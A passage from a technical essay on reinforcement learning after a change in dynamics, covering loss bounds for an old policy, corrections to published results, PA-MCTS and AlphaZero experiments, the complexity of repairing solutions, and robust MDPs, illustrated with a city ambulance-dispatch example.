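The middle bracket is never positive, because π₀ was the best policy at training. Each of the other two brackets compares one policy under two sets of dynamics, so each is at most ε. The old policy therefore loses at most 2ε. Lobel and Parr use the same argument for a policy trained on an inaccurate model. Any valid bound for a fixed policy can replace ε. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the loss is at most 18 using Theorem 1, 9 using the range of values, and 6.21 using Lobel and Parr's bound.

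On the chain itself the loss is zero, because the ambulance has no other action to choose. In some other problems, the old policy loses almost the full 6.21. Suppose a crew can follow one of two routines, A or B, until it reaches either a good state, which earns 1 per step forever, or a bad state, which earns 0 forever. In training, routine A earns nothing and leads to the good state with probability 0.05 per step, while routine B earns 0.44 per step and leads to the bad state with probability 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 3.10 and B is worth 3.03, so the old policy chooses A. If the two destinations are then swapped, the transition probabilities of each routine change by only 0.1 in L1 distance. But A is now worth 0 and B is worth 6.14, so the old policy loses 6.14. As B's reward per step approaches 0.45, the loss approaches 6.21.

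The doubling therefore reflects a real worst case, in which the old policy gets worse while an alternative it rejected gets better by the same amount. Most changes are not like this. Congestion, for example, usually slows many routes at once, and then the first bracket may be small or negative.

The old values alone also give a bound, but a much weaker one. If an agent chooses actions by looking one step ahead, using estimates of the optimal state values that are wrong by at most ε, it loses at most 2γε/(1−γ). Csáji and Monostori combine this standard result with their Theorem 11. With ε = 9 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 162. It applies to an agent that looks ahead with the new transition probabilities and uses old values only for the states it might reach. For the old policy itself, Pettet and colleagues give 2ε/(1−γ), or 180, as a special case of a theorem about combining old values with search.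 Both bounds allow for estimates that are wrong by ε in the most harmful direction at every decision. The three brackets avoid this because they use the fact that the old values are exactly right for an MDP close to the new one.

Csáji and Monostori also studied an agent that keeps its old values after a sudden change. They simulated a factory with 20 machines and a few dozen jobs. At a fixed moment, a machine broke down, a new machine became available, or a job arrived or was cancelled. Continuing to learn from the old values worked much better than starting again. They take this to suggest that values usually change much less than the worst case. That is plausible, but the agent could again correct its old values, while the city's old policy stays fixed.

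### When the old best action is still best

The old policy may also lose nothing at all, if the changes in value are too small to alter its choices. The action gap ψ₀(s) is the difference at training between the values of the best and the second-best action in state s. Theorem 1 implies that the value of the best action falls by at most ε, and that the value of any other action rises by at most ε. So if

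ψ₀(s) > 2ε,

the old best action in s is still the best one. If this holds in every state that the old policy can reach under the new dynamics, the old policy is still optimal and the city has no reason to retrain. The test needs only the old action values and η, both of which the city may have before it knows exactly how the roads have changed.

In practice, few gaps are large enough. In the earlier example of an ambulance that could move south or stay in the north, the two action values were 7.43 and 7, a gap of 0.43, so ε must be below 0.215. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 then requires η to be below 0.0024. Lobel and Parr's bound, which also holds for optimal action values, raises this limit to 0.0049. Yet if only that one chance of arrival changes and the values of the next states stay the same, moving remains the better choice until the L1 distance reaches 0.32.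 Both limits are much stricter because η permits a change of the same size at every other state and action, and these changes could build up over later steps.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 10, so the test can succeed with Theorem 1 only if η is below 0.056. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.005.

A better proof could not improve much on Lobel and Parr's bound. Suppose the crew must choose routine A or B permanently, and this time A earns 0.44 per step and B earns nothing. At training, A leads to the good state and B to the bad one, again with probability 0.05 per step, so A is worth 6.14 and B is worth 0. After the destinations swap, A is worth 3.03 and B is worth 3.10. The swap reduces A's lead by about 6.21, so a lead of 6.14 is not enough to keep A the best choice, and a general test for η = 0.1 has to require a gap of about 6.21.

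### Wasserstein limits need smooth values

Under a Lipschitz limit, the corresponding result is Property 6 of Lecarpentier and Rachelson. It compares the values of a fixed policy in two snapshots, taken at times t₀ and t, and claims that they differ by at most

|t − t₀| L_R/(1−γ), where L_R = L_r + L_p.

We can test this on the chain by raising its breakdown probability from 0 to 0.01 in one step. Let the distance between the working and broken states be 1. The W1 distance between the old and new distributions is then 0.01, so L_p = 0.01 is enough, and L_r = 0 because the rewards do not change. With γ = 0.9, Property 6 allows a fall of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The value actually falls from 10 to 1/0.109, or about 9.17. This fall of 0.83 is more than eight times what the property allows.

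The error is in the appendix, where Lecarpentier and Rachelson bound the part of the change that comes from moving probability:

Σ [r_t₀(s,a,s') + γV(s')] [p_t₀(s'|s,a) − p_t(s'|s,a)],

where V is the policy's value in the snapshot at t₀. They argue that this is at most W1 because the first bracket never exceeds 1/(1−γ). As with expected rewards, a bound on the size of a function does not limit how much it differs between nearby states. On the chain, the first bracket is larger by 9 if the next state is the working one, and the two states are only 1 apart.

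Property 6 is correct if we also assume that the first bracket changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between next states. This holds, for example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and any two states are at least 2/(1−γ) apart. At γ = 0.9 that distance is 20, so a grid with neighbouring cells 1 apart doesn't meet the spacing condition. Measuring distances in smaller units could satisfy it, but L_p would grow by the same factor. If we set the distance between the two states of the chain to 9, then L_p = 0.09 and the formula allows 0.9, which is enough.

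Instead of changing the units, we can put the missing term into the formula. Let K be the most that the first bracket can change per unit of distance. Moving probability then changes the value by at most K × W1 in one step, and the recursion from the proof of Theorem 1 gives

|t − t₀| (L_r + K L_p)/(1−γ).

With K = 9, this bound is 0.9 on the chain, which matches the bound from the range of values in the table above. Only the values at t₀ have to be smooth, so if t₀ is the time of training, the city can compute K from the values it already has. The old policy was optimal then, so the same K also limits the change in optimal values, and the old policy loses at most twice the bound.

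K can depend on the horizon. Suppose that, for every action, moving the current state by one unit changes the reward by at most k and the distribution over next states by at most c in W1. If γc is below 1, the optimal values then change by at most k/(1−γc) per unit of distance. On the chain, k = 1, and c = 1 because an ambulance stays in whichever state it is in, so the values change by at most 10 per unit. The corrected bound therefore contains the square of the horizon, as Theorem 1 does. The bound can be much better when initial differences fade. If c = 0.5, for example because two ambulances that start 2 km apart are on average 1 km apart after the next step, the values change by at most 1.8 per unit instead of 10.

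K is very large where values jump, as they do at a closed bridge, and it may be infinite on a road where the state records exact positions. The bound from the total-change limit needs only the range of the values.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson use Property 6 to choose cautious estimates for the ends of the branches in RATS. On the chain, with the snapshot taken before the change, the estimate is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. This is meant to be the worst case, but the true value is lower, at 9.17. The mistake does not affect their results on the Non-Stationary Bridge, because the search needed no estimates there.

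### How the two guarantees age

The bound from η does not depend on the time since training, provided that the limit still holds. The bound from L_p starts at zero and grows over time. Suppose the breakdown probability on the chain starts at 0, and the city knows only that it changes by at most 0.0005 per step. The table compares this case with that of a city that knows only that η = 0.1. Both cases use Lobel and Parr's bound, and the table also includes a second drift bound from the corrected Property 6.

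| Steps since training | Highest breakdown probability permitted by L_p | Fall allowed by the corrected Property 6 | Fall allowed by L_p with Lobel and Parr's bound | Fall allowed by η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 9 | 4.74 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 45 | 8.18 | 3.10 |

The Lipschitz limit gives the better guarantee for the first 100 steps, and the total-change limit does after that. A city that can justify both limits may use whichever bound is smaller at each step. A new snapshot resets the elapsed time for a planner like RATS but not for the old policy, which has not changed since training. However, if the city compares the snapshot with the training dynamics, it can replace L_p times the elapsed time with the measured distance between them.

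These figures compare the training dynamics with a single snapshot, so they assume that the dynamics stop changing at that point. If the dynamics keep changing while the old policy runs, the bound from η still holds as long as every later transition function is also within η of the training one, because the two processes still keep at least 1 − η/2 of their common probability at each step.

A Lipschitz limit permits more change at each later step, so its bound has to grow. For a policy that has been in use for n steps, the corrected bound becomes

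(L_r + K L_p) × [n/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)²].

The second term has the same effect as γ/(1−γ) extra steps of drift. In the example, these 9 steps add about 0.4 to every figure in the corrected Property 6 column. So even on the day it finishes training, the city can't rule out a fall of about 0.4 in its policy's value.

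## Combining the old policy with search after the change

A city that knows how its roads have changed can do more than put a bound on its loss. It can update its simulator, search for good actions before each decision, and keep the old action values as a second opinion. Pettet and colleagues call this policy-augmented Monte Carlo tree search (PA-MCTS). The method needs a simulator that matches the new dynamics, whereas the bounds on the old policy's loss needed only η. (In *Act as You Learn*, the agent has to learn the new dynamics as it goes.)

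### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates action values by simulating possible futures. It builds a tree that starts at the current state, and each iteration has four stages.

1. Selection: the program moves down the tree, choosing the action with the highest score at each node, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new node there.
3. Rollout: it simulates a future from the new node to the end of the planning horizon, usually with random actions.
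4. Back-propagation: it adds the resulting return to the average of every action on the path.

A common score for the selection stage is UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees),

Ḡ + c √(ln n_p / n_j),

where Ḡ is the action's average return so far, n_j is how often the program has tried the action, n_p is how often it has visited the node, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the program has rarely tried, so it returns to them now and then even if their early results were poor.

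This search converges to the optimal action given unlimited iterations, but after a limited number its choice can be far from optimal, particularly when there are many actions. Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey (2022), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search*, count 7.31 × 10²⁵ ways to assign 20 ambulances to 30 waiting locations, which is too many for any search to try each one even once.

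### Mixing two estimates

Let Q₀(s,a) be the optimal action value at training and G_t(s,a) the estimate from a search in the updated simulator. PA-MCTS chooses the action with the highest value of

α Q₀(s,a) + (1−α) G_t(s,a),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the old policy, and at α = 0 it is ordinary search. The old values are precise but describe the wrong roads. The search describes the right roads, but its estimates are noisy.

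In the ambulance example, the old values are 7.43 for moving south and 7 for staying in the north. Suppose that after the roads become congested, the search estimates 6.5 for moving and 7 for staying. At α = 0.5, the mixed values are 6.965 and 7, so the ambulance stays. At α = 0.75, they are about 7.2 and 7, so it moves. The decision changes from staying to moving at an α of about 0.54.

In the 2022 version, Pettet and colleagues mixed the old values into the score that guides selection, so the old values influenced which futures the search explored. In the 2024 version, they ran the search without the old values and mixed them in afterwards. They report that this works at least as well and makes the method easier to analyse. But if α stays fixed above zero, more iterations never remove the old policy's errors. The 2022 paper includes a variant in which α shrinks as the search proceeds, but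 its experiments don't use it.

### When the mixture picks the best action

Suppose that the old values are within ε of the new optimal action values, as in Theorem 1, and that the search estimates are within δ of them. The mixed value of every action is then within αε + (1−α)δ of the truth. Let ψ_t(s) be the action gap under the new dynamics. Theorem 2 of Pettet and colleagues states that PA-MCTS chooses the optimal action in s if

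αε + (1−α)δ ≤ ψ_t(s)/2.

The proof takes one step. The best action's mixed value can be too low by at most the left side and any other action's can be too high by the same amount, so together these errors can close a gap of at most twice the left side. (If they close it exactly, the result is a tie.)

The left side is a weighted average of ε and δ, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1, depending on which error is smaller. The theorem therefore gives no reason to mix. Mixing can still help when the two estimates are wrong about different actions. Suppose three depots have true values of 5, 4 and 4. The old values are 5, 6 and 3, and the search estimates are 5, 3 and 6. The old policy chooses the second depot and the search chooses the third, but the averages are 5, 4.5 and 4.5, so an equal mixture correctly chooses the first. Theorem 2 does not guarantee this result, because both errors are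 as large as 2, which would require a gap of 4, and the gap is only 1.

### The error in Corollary 2.2

The city does not know ψ_t, because it depends on the new optimal values. Pettet and colleagues therefore look for a test that uses the old gap ψ₀ instead. They prove in Corollary 2.1 that ψ_t ≤ ψ₀ + 2ε, which is correct, and then replace ψ_t in Theorem 2 with this upper bound. Corollary 2.2 claims that PA-MCTS chooses the optimal action if

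αε + (1−α)δ ≤ ψ₀/2 + ε.

This doesn't follow. Theorem 2 requires the new gap to be large enough, but Corollary 2.1 gives only an upper bound on that gap, so it can't show that this condition holds.

At α = 1 the condition becomes ε ≤ ψ₀/2 + ε, which always holds, so the corollary would imply that the old policy is optimal after any change. If δ is no larger than ε, the condition holds for every other α too. In the ambulance example with ε = 1 and δ = 0.2, the corollary implies that moving (α = 1) and staying (α = 0) are both optimal, although only one can be when there are no ties.

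Corollary 2.3 solves the same condition for α, and Pettet and colleagues present it as a way to find values of α that guarantee the optimal action. It has the same fault. The experiments do not depend on either corollary, because they choose α by simulation. (The proofs are in the appendix of the online version. Pettet and colleagues presented the work at AAMAS 2024, a conference on autonomous agents, as an extended abstract.)

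### A valid test

A valid test needs a lower bound on the new gap. As in the previous section, the old best action a* now leads every other action by at least ψ₀ − 2ε, so it is still the best if ψ₀ > 2ε.

It remains to make sure that PA-MCTS chooses it. In the old values, a* leads by at least ψ₀. In the search estimates, it leads by at least ψ₀ − 2ε − 2δ, because each estimate may be wrong by another δ. The lead in the mixture is therefore at least

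αψ₀ + (1−α)(ψ₀ − 2ε − 2δ) = ψ₀ − 2(1−α)(ε + δ).

So PA-MCTS is certain to choose the optimal action if

ψ₀ > 2ε and ψ₀ > 2(1−α)(ε + δ).

The condition ψ₀ > 2ε certifies the old action without any search. When it holds, searching can only confirm that action or, if α is too low, wrongly replace it. The test therefore can never justify switching to a new action, which is the reason for searching.

The city has to use the search estimates to justify a switch. If one action's estimate exceeds every other action's by more than 2δ, that action is optimal, whatever the old values were. In the ambulance example, staying leads by 0.5 in the search, so δ = 0.2 is small enough to show that staying is optimal. But δ is usually unknown, and Pettet and colleagues give no way to calculate it for a search that has to stop early.

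They also give a test for whether PA-MCTS has chosen a better action than the search alone would have. Their Proposition 1 adds the old value and the search estimate for each of the two actions, and requires the sum for PA-MCTS's choice to be at least 2ε higher. This test is valid but stricter than it needs to be. It is enough for the old value of PA-MCTS's choice to be more than 2ε higher, and adding the search estimates can only reduce that lead, because the other action has the highest search estimate.

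### The loss over a whole run

Theorem 3 limits the total loss of an agent that uses PA-MCTS at every step. Compared with the best policy for the new dynamics, it loses at most

2(αε + (1−α)δ)/(1−γ).

The agent can lose up to twice the mixed error at each decision, and the discounted sum of these losses gives the factor 1/(1−γ). At α = 1 the bound on the total loss is 2ε/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 100 times as large as the direct bound of 2ε from the previous section.

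For Frozen Lake, even ε itself is far too large to be useful. At the greatest slipperiness η = 4/3, and with γ = 0.99 and R = 1,

ε = 0.99 × (4/3) / 0.01² = 13,200,

although returns lie between 0 and 1. The valid test would require an action gap above 26,400. Theorem 3 at α = 1 allows a loss of 2.64 million.

### Experiments on two grids

Pettet and colleagues test PA-MCTS in four OpenAI Gym environments. They train a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a neural network that estimates action values, under the original dynamics. They then change the dynamics once and compare four methods: the old DDQN, MCTS alone, AlphaZero with a network from before the change, and PA-MCTS. Every search uses a simulator of the new dynamics.

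The weight α is chosen by running PA-MCTS in the new simulator with several values and few iterations, then keeping the value with the highest return. In the cart-pole task, 25 iterations per decision gave nearly the same weights as 100. This sweep took 80 seconds with the values tested in parallel.

The Frozen Lake map has nine cells. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and there are holes in the cell to the agent's right and in the bottom left corner. On ice with good grip, the old policy goes down, then right to the centre, and reaches the goal in two more moves. Cliff Walking has 48 cells. Its shortest route takes 13 moves and passes through ten cells directly above the cliff.

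These maps are small enough that one can calculate how the old policy should perform. In Cliff Walking at a slip of 0.1, the agent survives each of the ten dangerous moves with probability 0.9, so its chance of reaching the goal is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The score on the unchanged cliff is 0.88, the value of a reward of 1 discounted over 13 steps at γ = 0.99. So the old policy should score about 0.35 × 0.88 = 0.31. For Frozen Lake, the calculation requires solving a few linear equations for the probability of reaching the goal from each cell.

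In the table, the lower limit from η is the score if the old policy succeeds only when every move goes as planned. Each move goes as planned with probability at least 1 − η/2. The next column gives the score calculated from the map, assuming the Frozen Lake agent goes down from the centre (going right is equally good on ice with good grip). The other columns give the scores Pettet and colleagues measured.

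| Environment and η | Lower limit from η | Old policy, calculated | Old network | MCTS | AlphaZero | PA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.333 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.830 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.830 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.733 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.522 | 0.560 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.133 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.260 | 0.764 | 0.235 | 0.796 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.333 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.866 | 0.114 | 0.936 |
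| Cliff Walking, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.880 | 0.869 | 0.874 | 0.880 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.700 | 0.270 | 0.700 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.102 | 0.459 | 0.081 | 0.459 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.173 | 0.012 | 0.173 |

The calculated scores are close to the measured ones in every row, so the old network does behave like the optimal policy for the original dynamics. (The appendix gives 100 runs per result, but the margins of error beside the Frozen Lake scores are small enough to suggest about 1,000.)

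At the largest change in Frozen Lake, the old network's score falls from 1.0 to 0.12, while PA-MCTS reaches 0.936. Most of that improvement comes from the search, which reaches 0.866 alone. In Cliff Walking, the old values add nothing after the change. The sweep gives α = 0 there, so PA-MCTS is identical to MCTS and has the same scores.

The search does better on the most slippery ice than on moderately slippery ice because avoiding the holes takes fewer moves there. On this map, an agent can avoid falling altogether by never aiming in a direction from which it could slip into a hole. In the starting cell, for example, it pushes against the left edge and waits to slide down. This strategy takes 21 moves on average when all three directions are equally likely. At η = 0.333, where the agent rarely slips, it takes about 160, so with γ = 0.99 the quicker, riskier route is worth more.

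PA-MCTS still falls well short of the best policy in some settings. At η = 0.733, the policy that never falls has a discounted value of about 0.71, whereas PA-MCTS reaches the goal in only 59% of runs, and discounting would lower its value further. In Cliff Walking, the agent can climb to the top row, walk along it and climb back whenever it slips. If the score is a reward of 1 discounted at 0.99, this policy is worth about 0.81, 0.69 and 0.46 at the three levels of slip. PA-MCTS scores 0.70, 0.46 and 0.17.

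### Gravity, heavier poles and wind

In CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 2,500 steps. The original gravity is 9.8 and the original pole weighs 0.1 kg. The table gives the average number of steps.

| Setting | Old network | MCTS | AlphaZero | PA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
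| Gravity 20 | 2,500 | 918 | 2,279 | 2,500 |
| Gravity 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Gravity 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Pole 1.0 kg | 500 | 893 | 1,340 | 2,500 |
| Pole 1.2 kg | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Pole 1.3 kg | 475 | 904 | 1,346 | 904 |
| Pole 1.5 kg | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best evidence for mixing comes from the test at gravity 50. The old network alone keeps the pole up for 22 steps and the search alone for 779, but together they reach the maximum. The old network evidently still ranks many actions correctly, even though it soon lets the pole fall when used alone.

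AlphaZero wins at 1.2 kg and 1.3 kg, by about 380 and 440 steps. Pettet and colleagues nevertheless write in the caption of their results table that PA-MCTS "comprehensively outperforms" the other methods, including AlphaZero. (The old network's 500 steps at 1.0 kg are also suspicious. The score has no variation at all, and CartPole's default time limit is 500 steps, so these runs may simply have ended at the wrong limit.)

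In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft, and the change adds wind. The old network's score falls from 256 without wind to 113 in the strongest wind, while MCTS scores between −77 and −119. PA-MCTS sets α to 1 or close to it and scores almost the same as the old network. AlphaZero's training did not converge after 96 hours, so little can be concluded about the method from its scores of around −250.

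Because the old network and MCTS are both special cases of PA-MCTS, a good choice of α almost guarantees that PA-MCTS matches the better of the two. The test of whether mixing helps is therefore whether PA-MCTS beats both. It does in 7 of the 17 changed settings, all of them in CartPole or Frozen Lake, and ties with at least one in the other ten. A tie is still useful to a city that doesn't know in advance whether to trust its old policy or its search.

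In one of the 2022 experiments, also on CartPole, Pettet and colleagues raised the mass of the cart from 1 kg to 25 kg, and PA-MCTS did not significantly improve on MCTS at any α they tried. They suggest that they may have missed the best α, that the environment may have changed too much, or that the available forces may be too weak to balance a pole on such a heavy cart.

Pettet and colleagues also test PA-MCTS with a slightly wrong simulator by adding random noise to the gravity that the agent perceives. PA-MCTS still beats AlphaZero in most cases. But the main comparison uses a gravity of 500, so even the largest noise, with a standard deviation of 10, is only 2% of the true value. A city's estimate of congestion could easily be off by more than 2%.

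Keplinger and colleagues later tested PA-MCTS with a fixed α in dynamics that kept changing, and gave the agent an up-to-date model. PA-MCTS scored highest on CartPole and RATS scored highest on Frozen Lake. On Cliff Walking, AlphaZero was far ahead of PA-MCTS, the reverse of the 2024 result.

### Why an old network can mislead a search

AlphaZero also combines old knowledge with a search of the new dynamics, yet on the two grids it does no better than the old network alone after the change. The difference is that AlphaZero uses its network inside the tree. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, explain how this can go wrong. AlphaZero selects the action with the highest value of

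Q̄ + C π(a|s) √N / (1 + N_a),

where Q̄ is the action's average value so far, π(a|s) is the probability that the old network gives to the action, N and N_a count the visits to the node and to the action, and C is a constant. So the search mostly explores what the old policy would have done. At the edge of the tree, the old network also estimates the value of the new state, in place of a rollout. Both parts of the formula therefore depend on outdated knowledge.

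Suppose an agent stands at a door that was open during training and is now closed. Walking into it has no effect and no penalty, and the old network still gives the position a high value. In the search tree, each failed attempt reduces that value only through discounting. At γ = 0.95, halving the value takes about 14 consecutive attempts, so the agent may use up its whole search before it tries other actions.

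Tamassia and Böhmer propose three changes. They set C to zero, so that the search follows its current value estimates and looks further ahead. They keep the useful part of the tree after each move instead of starting again. They also remove any action that returns the search to a state already on the same path, which stops the search from repeatedly walking into the door.

They test this on mazes of 64 cells with two walls, each with one gap. In the hardest tests, both gaps move to the opposite side after training. AlphaZero hardly improves there even with a larger search, while the modified search finds nearly the best route with a small one. Removing loops matters most. Without it, the score in these tests falls almost to zero, and a search of 512 nodes still didn't get around the obstacle. (The method assumes that every action has a certain outcome. On slippery ice, an action that returns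 to an earlier state may still be the right one, so the agent could not simply remove it.)

Moving a gap gives η = 2, because some actions now lead with certainty to a different cell. After the same change, a search with the same outdated network can succeed or fail, so a limit on the change in dynamics is not enough to predict the outcome.

### What η predicts in the experiments

Within each grid, the old network's score falls as η rises, because the experimenters change only the probability of slipping.

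Across environments, a larger η can go with a smaller loss. The old policy loses two thirds of its score in Cliff Walking at an η of 0.2, but only 17% in Frozen Lake at 0.333. The old route along the cliff has ten moves on which a single slip is fatal, while Frozen Lake has fewer dangerous moves and some slips there do no harm. Predicting the loss therefore requires knowing where the old policy goes and what happens if the agent slips there.

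In CartPole, η is 2 for every change in gravity, yet performance does not drop at gravity 20 and falls to 22 of 2,500 steps at gravity 50. The 2022 network, which was trained separately, had a result between these two at gravity 30. A distance that accounts for how far the next state moves, such as W1, would distinguish these changes but would not show how large a change makes the pole fall.

The lower limits in the table show that η can be informative for short tasks. At η = 0.2 in Cliff Walking, a 13-move route is guaranteed to score at least 0.22, and the old network scores 0.291. For the same change, Theorem 1 gives an ε of 1,980. The theorem allows for errors over an effective horizon of 100 steps, while the limit in the table counts only the moves the old policy needs.

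But a city that can run PA-MCTS has little need for any of these limits. The method requires a simulator of the new dynamics, and the city can run the old policy in that simulator to measure its loss directly. The sweep over α does this at α = 1. So η is useful mainly before the city knows the new dynamics, when it may still be able to bound how far they have moved.

### Searching, retraining and solving again

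Pettet and colleagues justify the search by how long retraining takes. Updating the DDQN took 1,866 seconds for Frozen Lake and 2,917 for Cliff Walking, and updating AlphaZero took 3,900 and 6,097. PA-MCTS took less than a second in both, with 3,000 iterations for Frozen Lake and 1,000 for Cliff Walking. On CartPole, PA-MCTS took 49 seconds with 100 iterations and 249 with 300, while updating the DDQN took 430.

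Retraining happens once, though, while the agent has to search again before every decision. A service that makes thousands of decisions will eventually do better to retrain, and it can search in the meantime. The grids are also quick to solve again. Frozen Lake has only nine states, so a computer that knows the new slip probabilities can find the exact optimal policy in a fraction of a second, without a neural network. The speed of PA-MCTS matters for problems with far too many states to solve this way.

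Peng and Papadimitriou (2024), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, ask whether one could avoid the delay by repairing the old solution instead of computing a new one. They consider an undiscounted MDP with S states, A actions, a horizon of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Each change moves probability from one next state to another for a single state-action pair. After each change, an algorithm must report the approximate optimal value of the starting state.

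They prove that even for such changes, no algorithm can keep the average time per update much below SAH in the worst case. A faster algorithm could not even reliably distinguish an optimal value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100. Solving the MDP from scratch by sampling takes time proportional to SAH³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy. The time to repair the old solution can therefore grow with the number of states and actions almost as fast as the time to start again. Updates this slow are practical with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, where SAH is one million, but not with 10²⁵ ways to place the ambulances.

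The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved but widely accepted conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that for some logical puzzles with yes-or-no variables, no method is much faster than trying every combination of values. If it is true, a certain problem about two lists of n small sets takes time close to n², about as long as comparing every pair. The problem is to decide whether some set in the first list contains a whole set from the second, or whether all such pairs overlap only slightly.

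Peng and Papadimitriou turn this problem into an MDP. The agent chooses a set from the first list and moves to a random element of it. For each set in the second list in turn, they update the MDP so that only the elements of that set lead to a reward. The optimal value is then high exactly when some set in the first list contains the current one. Going through the whole second list takes only slightly more than n updates, because the sets are small. If each update took much less time than n, the whole comparison would take much less than n², contradicting the conjecture. (The full construction gives the agent several attempts, which widens the difference between high and low values.)

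Each of these changes is small in that it affects only one state-action pair, but switching an element from reward to no reward moves all of its probability, so the L1 distance is 2. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out quick repairs when every transition probability changes only slightly. If η is small enough that ε is below the accuracy the city needs, the old values don't need repair.

The result also applies to a search from the current state, because the theorem requires only the value of the starting state, which is what a search estimates. A search that always achieved a small δ after every update would therefore need time close to S × A × H in the worst case. If the search uses random rollouts, this conclusion requires the conjecture to cover randomised algorithms. PA-MCTS can be fast on many problems, but no fixed number of iterations can guarantee a small δ on all of them.

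New actions are much easier to handle than changes to existing ones. For example, a city can update its values faster after a new bridge opens than after an existing bridge becomes congested. When the only changes are new actions, Peng and Papadimitriou's algorithm keeps the value accurate to within a chosen error e. Its average time per update grows like H⁵/e³, up to logarithmic factors, and does not grow in proportion to the number of states. This is possible because a new action can never lower an optimal value, so the estimates only have to increase, and the algorithm passes on an increase only when it is large enough to matter.

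## Training a policy against every permitted change

A city can't run PA-MCTS until it knows the new dynamics. But if it can set a limit in advance on how much the dynamics will change, it can use training to look for the policy with the best worst case over all the permitted dynamics. Researchers call this problem a robust MDP, and it goes back to Satia and Lave in 1973. RATS also plans for the worst case, but it does so before each decision, whereas here the city does the work before using the policy.

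Let U(s,a) be the set of permitted distributions over next states after action a in state s. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the robust Bellman equation, which for rewards r(s,a) is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ × min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s') V(s') ].

The city chooses an action, and an imagined opponent then chooses the worst permitted distribution. Without the minimum, the equation would be the ordinary one for optimal values. To solve it with the minimum, one starts with any guess for V, computes the right side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

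### The worst case inside an L1 ball

Under the total-change limit, U(s,a) is an L1 ball containing every distribution within L1 distance η of the training distribution. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected next value is 7.8. If η = 0.4, the opponent may move η/2 = 0.2 of the probability. The most damaging move is from the best next state to the worst, which lowers the expected value by 10 per unit of probability moved. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 5.8.

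With η = 1.4, the opponent could move a probability of 0.7. It would take all 0.6 from the best state and another 0.1 from the second-best state, leaving an expected value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

A computer therefore only has to sort the next states by value. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a method whose running time is almost proportional to the size of the problem, so a robust update takes little longer than an ordinary one. In the paper's experiments, its algorithms were up to 10,000 times faster than a leading linear-programming solver. Sorting isn't enough under a W1 limit, because the distance between states also matters.

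### Rectangularity

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state-action pair. This is correct only if the opponent's choice for one pair never restricts its choice for another, an assumption called (s,a)-rectangularity. The formula of Pettet and colleagues satisfies this assumption because it caps the change in each pair separately. If the cap applied to the total change across all pairs, the opponent would have to divide the allowed change among them, and the equation would overestimate the damage the opponent can do.

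Real congestion rarely satisfies rectangularity. Suppose exactly one of two river crossings will close, but the city doesn't know which. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, an opponent chooses separately for each action, so it closes both crossings and no ambulance gets across. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the permitted changes for different actions in the same state depend on each other. One crossing then stays open, and a crew that chooses at random gets across half the time. The best policy may therefore have to be random under s-rectangularity, whereas under (s,a)-rectangularity some deterministic policy is always optimal.

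The weaker assumption makes the worst case harder to compute, because the opponent's changes must be optimized over several actions at once. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a method for L1 limits that is roughly 10 to 430 times faster than the commercial solver CPLEX. The speedup doesn't affect the quality of the resulting policy.

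With neither assumption, the problem is hard in general. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. The proof encodes the search for a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls such problems "very unwieldy". Grand-Clément also proves that the equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the permitted set is s-rectangular, or becomes so when all mixtures of its members are added.

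### A floor that survives jumps

Starting from state s, the robust policy earns at least the solution V(s) on average, as long as the dynamics stay inside the ball. This holds even if the dynamics jump from one edge of the ball to the other at every step.

Grand-Clément proves this by showing that, against a fixed policy, the opponent faces an MDP of its own, in which its actions are the permitted distributions. Every such MDP has a best policy that depends only on the current state, not on time. The worst fixed dynamics are therefore as bad as any sequence of jumps.

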